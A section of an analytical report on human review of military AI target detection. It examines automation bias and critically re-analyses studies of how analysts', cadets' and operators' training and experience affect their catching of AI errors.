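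### When a less accurate result is acceptable

A check can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets, of which 950 are valid, and a reviewer stops 60% of the invalid ones but also 10% of the valid ones. She prevents 30 wrong strikes but holds up 95 valid ones, so the share of right decisions falls from 95% to 88.5%. The check is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as holding up a valid one (95 ÷ 30). Few commanders would put that ratio so low if a wrong strike could hit a school.

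If missing a wrong output is L times as bad as overturning a right one, the condition becomes c/o > a/[(1 − a)L]. With a 95% accurate AI and an L of 10, c/o has to exceed 1.9 instead of 19. L can also be less than 1, which raises the required ratio. For example, when the AI flags a launcher near a convoy's route, wrongly rejecting the flag may be worse than accepting a false one.

A check also protects against a drop in the AI's accuracy that nobody has noticed yet. The valley reviewer lowers overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the AI is right 95% of the time, but she raises it by 29 points if a new kind of camouflage reduces the AI's accuracy to 60%. She therefore improves the long-run average if the AI spends more than about 4% of the time at 60%, provided that the camouflage doesn't make her less accurate too.

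Legal responsibility is a separate reason to keep a human check. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that AI can't bear responsibility for harm, so people should approve consequential decisions. If the law requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. Both meta-analyses found that people did better with AI on average.

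A person's approval doesn't make a decision more accurate, though, and someone with only seconds to review each target may take responsibility without properly checking anything. The reviewer also doesn't have to replace the AI's label with her own to be responsible for a strike. If she can hold a doubtful target and send it to someone with better evidence, a mistaken doubt causes a delay instead of a wrong answer. Her unit can then let her question many more outputs than it could if her first judgement were final.

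## Whether experience and short courses make operators catch more errors

A unit that lets its reviewers hold doubtful targets will probably look for experienced people to do the job and send the rest on a short course. It first has to ask what kind of experience each reviewer has, because someone can serve for 20 years without ever working with the detector she is checking.

### Four kinds of experience

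Suppose three people could review the launcher detector's boxes. A warrant officer has worked in intelligence for 20 years but has spent the last eight running an office. A young analyst reads raw images every day and recognises launchers easily but has never used the detector. A lieutenant has used chatbots since school and this detector for six months but can't tell a launcher from a fuel tanker.

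The warrant officer has years in the job and knows what commanders ask for and whom to call about a doubtful target, but he may no longer be good at reading raw images. The young analyst is skilled at the task, so she can judge the image inside one of the detector's boxes for herself. The lieutenant has learned from using the detector that it misses vehicles under netting. He may have learned from using AI in general only that it makes mistakes, which gives him no reason to doubt one box more than another.

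Most people have a mixture of these kinds of experience, so a study that compares "experts" with "novices" seldom shows which kind mattered. The Navy's comparison of robotics trainees with five ISR specialists couldn't show this. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee good checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

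### A 30-minute course for intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a short course on 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. The analysts judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated. No AI assistant suggested an answer, so the study can't show whether the course would reduce automation bias. The task is still relevant to checking, because an analyst who uses a picture as independent evidence needs to know that it is genuine.

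An expert taught the course remotely, using 32 slides with 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The slides covered five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an artificial style such as waxy skin, objects that couldn't work, physically impossible shadows or reflections, and details that don't fit the culture or period. The expert warned against relying on any single clue. The real images showed that ordinary photographs have flaws too, such as compression marks.

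Each analyst judged about 40 images before the course and 40 after it, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. The analysts had 30 minutes for each batch, with no time limit on individual images, and averaged 27 seconds per image.

The researchers divided the images into Set A and Set B, then randomly assigned each analyst to judge either A before the course and B after it, or B before and A after. This crossover design gives each set a "before" score from one group and an "after" score from the other, so a reader can compare scores on the same images. If every analyst had judged the sets in the same order, an easier second set would have looked like improvement from the course.

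Kamali and colleagues report that the course raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a baseline of 72%. They put the gain at 14 points on real images (0.7 to 27.7) and 4 points on AI-generated ones (−5.8 to 13.8), and conclude that the course mainly stopped analysts from mistaking real photographs for fakes. However, the paper's coefficients imply a smaller gain, mostly on the AI-generated images.

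| Images | Before the course | After the course | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| All, Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| Real, Set A | 67% | 71% | 4 |
| Real, Set B | 61% | 63% | 2 |
| AI-generated, Set A | 78% | 87% | 9 |
| AI-generated, Set B | 77% | 84% | 7 |

On average, accuracy rose by about 5.5 points overall, 3 points on real images and 8 points on AI-generated ones. (The coefficients are rounded, so these figures could be off by a point or so.)

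The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements. Analysts who went from Set B to Set A improved by 10 points, and those who went from A to B improved by 1. Let t be the effect of the course and e the amount by which Set A was easier. The first group gained t + e = 10 and the second t − e = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2e = 9, so the reported gain is twice the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two equations gives t = 5.5. The 40-point gain that the paper reports on portraits has the same problem and could mean that Set A had easier portraits.

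The paper's signal detection analysis avoids the problem because it averages over both orders. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion (c) moved by 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, but this shift could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The percentages in the table above imply almost the same changes. A 14-point gain on real images and a 4-point gain on fakes would have moved the criterion towards calling images real.

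The analysts got better at telling real images from fakes, rather than only becoming more suspicious. The course also seems to have given them more to look for. Before it, their written reasons included "fingers" and "something looks off". Afterwards, one analyst wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The share of comments that named a specific clue rose from 33% to 42%, though only 11 analysts commented both before and after the course, and a language model classified the comments.

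Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 40 images rather than from the course. Every analyst took the course between the two batches, so the design can't separate the two effects. Practice alone probably taught them little, because the interface apparently gave no feedback, but a comparison group that spent the half hour on something else would have shown how much it contributed. Five test images had also appeared on the slides. Kamali and colleagues repeated their analysis without those images, but they used the same comparison between groups, so the result doesn't show how much the overlap contributed to the 5.5 points.

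The analysts took the second test immediately after the course, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well a month later. Kamali and colleagues note that the benefit of a Facebook campaign teaching people to spot false news faded over time. The course used images from 2024 systems such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and newer systems may make different mistakes.

Half of the test images were fakes, probably a far higher share than an analyst would see at work. If 20 of 1,000 images were AI-generated, an analyst with the average accuracy after the course would catch 17 of the fakes but also reject about 323 of the 980 real photographs. Before the course, she would have caught 15 or 16 fakes and rejected about 353 real photographs. An analyst who knew that fakes were rare would presumably reject fewer images, but the experiment didn't test this.

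### Which analysts did better

Kamali and colleagues also grouped the analysts by experience in digital forensics (examining digital files for signs such as tampering) and by how often they used generative AI. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Analysts | Accuracy before the course | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No forensics experience | 62.7% (57.9 to 67.5) | 9.2 (3.5 to 14.2) |
| Less than a year | 74.5% (68.8 to 80.3) | 5.4 (0.5 to 10.0) |
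| More than a year | 73.9% (66.4 to 80.7) | 2.0 (−3.9 to 8.3) |
| Rarely use generative AI | 68.4% (60.5 to 76.1) | 2.9 (−3.3 to 9.0) |
| Use it occasionally | 73.0% (65.7 to 80.7) | 6.0 (−1.3 to 13.2) |
| Use it frequently or daily | 72.4% (67.4 to 77.5) | 7.2 (3.9 to 10.0) |

Each group had about ten people, and Kamali and colleagues warn that such small groups can give unstable results. Even the difference between a gain of 9.2 points and one of 2.0 could be due to chance (p is about 0.08, by a rough calculation from the intervals). The gains average about 5.5 points across the forensics groups and slightly less across the AI-use groups, which also supports the smaller overall effect.

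If the patterns are real, analysts with less forensics experience gained more from the course, perhaps because they had more to learn, and those who used AI more also gained more. To predict how much the course would help an analyst, a unit would therefore need to know which kind of experience she lacked.

Before the course, intelligence analysts had no measurable advantage over members of the public. The public had scored about 72% on real images and 76% on AI-generated ones from the larger collection that supplied the test images, close to the analysts' results. Forensics experience is more relevant to the task, and analysts who had some did better than those who had none, though having more than a year of it seemed to add no further benefit.

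Even so, an experienced imagery analyst may be better than the public at recognising a launcher, because reading images gives her practice with vehicles. But she may never have practised spotting fakes.

Other short courses have had mixed results, according to Kamali and colleagues' review. Training tested by Chen and co-workers improved people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it by 5 points on real ones. Bray and co-workers found no significant improvement from written checklists without pictures. Geissler and co-workers compared five ways of teaching people to spot AI-generated images and found that pictures with the flaws pointed out worked best. The other methods included practice with feedback and an explanation of the underlying knowledge. For ISR operators, the equivalent would be a set of images on which their own detector drew false boxes, each with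 a note on what caused the error.

### General use of AI

Many of Maven's newer users have probably used AI at home or at school. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to examine how a background in AI affects how people respond to its advice.

The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using the shapes of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

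Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it or writing code. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more recognise its limits.

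The fall at the upper end is uncertain because few participants had a strong background in AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants also weren't randomly assigned their backgrounds, so those with the most AI background may have differed in other ways.

More importantly, the main result measures how often people changed their answers, which may have little to do with how many errors they caught. Suppose an AI disagrees with each of two people 100 times and is right 50 of those times. One person changes 25 answers, 20 of them when the AI is right, and gains 15 right answers overall. The other follows the AI less, changing 16 answers, but only 8 of them when the AI is right, and gains none overall.

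Horowitz and Kahn provide some evidence on accuracy. They studied people who had scored below 60% in practice, looking at answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after advice. The share of these changes that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests better judgement, but the measure leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer after the AI had corrected it.

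Skill at the task had a separate effect. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. The skilled group changed about 20% of their answers when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was not, but the least skilled changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

In this experiment, however, the description of the AI's testing did not indicate its accuracy. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, even the "extensively" tested AI was right only half the time. Anyone who could identify the aircraft was better off ignoring the AI's advice. The same reluctance to accept advice would be harmful with a detector that is right 95% of the time.

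### Cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

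| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right (same base) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The estimates in the last row are adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. Their 95% intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

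AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' greater knowledge of AI doesn't readily explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may have helped, but say they can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The Army selects its cadets, and they took the survey for a little course credit. The public sample came from nine countries three years earlier and did barely better in practice than guessing, which may mean that many people weren't trying hard.

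Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets were just as likely as the public to reject correct advice, but the number of rounds in their analysis makes this doubtful. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round included AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice, so the 44% figure can't show how common under-reliance was.

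The comparison of how often people followed wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answer. But a low rate could come from good judgement or from ignoring all advice. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to report how often cadets with a wrong first answer accepted the AI's correction.

One result does suggest that cadets considered the adviser's record. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told its testing was incomplete, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Cadets may therefore use accurate test results well if their units provide them.

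The cadets are future officers in their early twenties, so the study doesn't measure the effect of long service. Kahn and colleagues recommend running similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. Those results would be especially useful to an ISR unit, because its senior people may have the most years in the job but the least recent practice with images.

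### Expectations of an AI pilot

General experience with AI can also change what people expect from a system. In Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, 27 people in a flight simulator each played an intelligence analyst aboard an AI-piloted aircraft. They searched for hostile ships among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego.

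Participants without AI experience tended to be less satisfied with the AI pilot and said they had expected more of it. A disappointed newcomer might check the AI more carefully or might ignore it when it was right. The study recorded participants' opinions but didn't report whether they caught the AI's errors. Agbeyibor and colleagues say that the mix of participants was unbalanced and that future studies should control for both AI and flight experience.

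A weak trend in the ISR game used by Bowers and colleagues suggests that general experience with AI may interfere with learning about a particular system. Frequent chatbot users should therefore still train on a new detector.

### When to take over from a robot

Familiarity with a system can help an operator decide when to leave it alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. The participants were staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers did not study any of them as military operators.

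In each tunnel, the researchers arranged for the robot to run into trouble at a certain point, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that moment and measured how much ground the robot covered.

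The researchers classified 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. Experienced participants waited until nearer the failure, which gave the robot time to recover by itself. One intermediate participant's rule of thumb was to let the robot struggle against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before helping.

Robots covered more ground after experienced or intermediate supervisors intervened than after novices did or when the robots had no help. Robots supervised by novices did not do significantly better than those with no help (p = 0.13). Intervening when a robot is working well is like overturning a correct detection, and some of the novices' interventions made things worse.

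In one tunnel, the robot did best without any help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected the mistake. Most had presumably used their single intervention by then.

The results don't show that waiting itself helped, because experienced people also placed better waypoints. Their waypoints pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while the others often sent it on detours. The limit of one intervention also favoured waiting, because someone who helped early could do nothing when the robot later got stuck, whereas a real operator could step in again.

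The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the main differences in ground covered, but these are hard to reconcile with their overall test of those differences, which gave p = 0.036. The test of intervention times also seems to treat 108 runs by 27 people as runs by 108 different people. Only five participants were experienced, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the result.

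It is also unclear which kind of experience made the difference. The researchers counted people as experienced if they had used the simulator a great deal or had a strong background in AI and robotics. The intermediate group knew something about AI or robotics but had never used the simulator. They also waited longer than novices and got better results, so general knowledge of robots may have been enough to make them wait. Their robots covered slightly less ground than the experienced group's, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05).

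Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Of the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced people 6.8 and intermediate people 4.2, even though the intermediate people did better than the novices. A commander who asked for confident volunteers would have been as likely to get a novice as an experienced person, and would have passed over the intermediate people.

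Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, but it might not ask when it was only exploring the same tunnel twice.

The same simulator could show whether timing or placement mattered more. The researchers could rerun each waypoint that a novice placed early from the time when experienced people usually intervened, then rerun the experienced people's waypoints from the novices' earlier times. If the novices' waypoints worked well at the later time, a unit could teach new operators to wait. If they still failed, the operators would need practice in reading the terrain and choosing a route.
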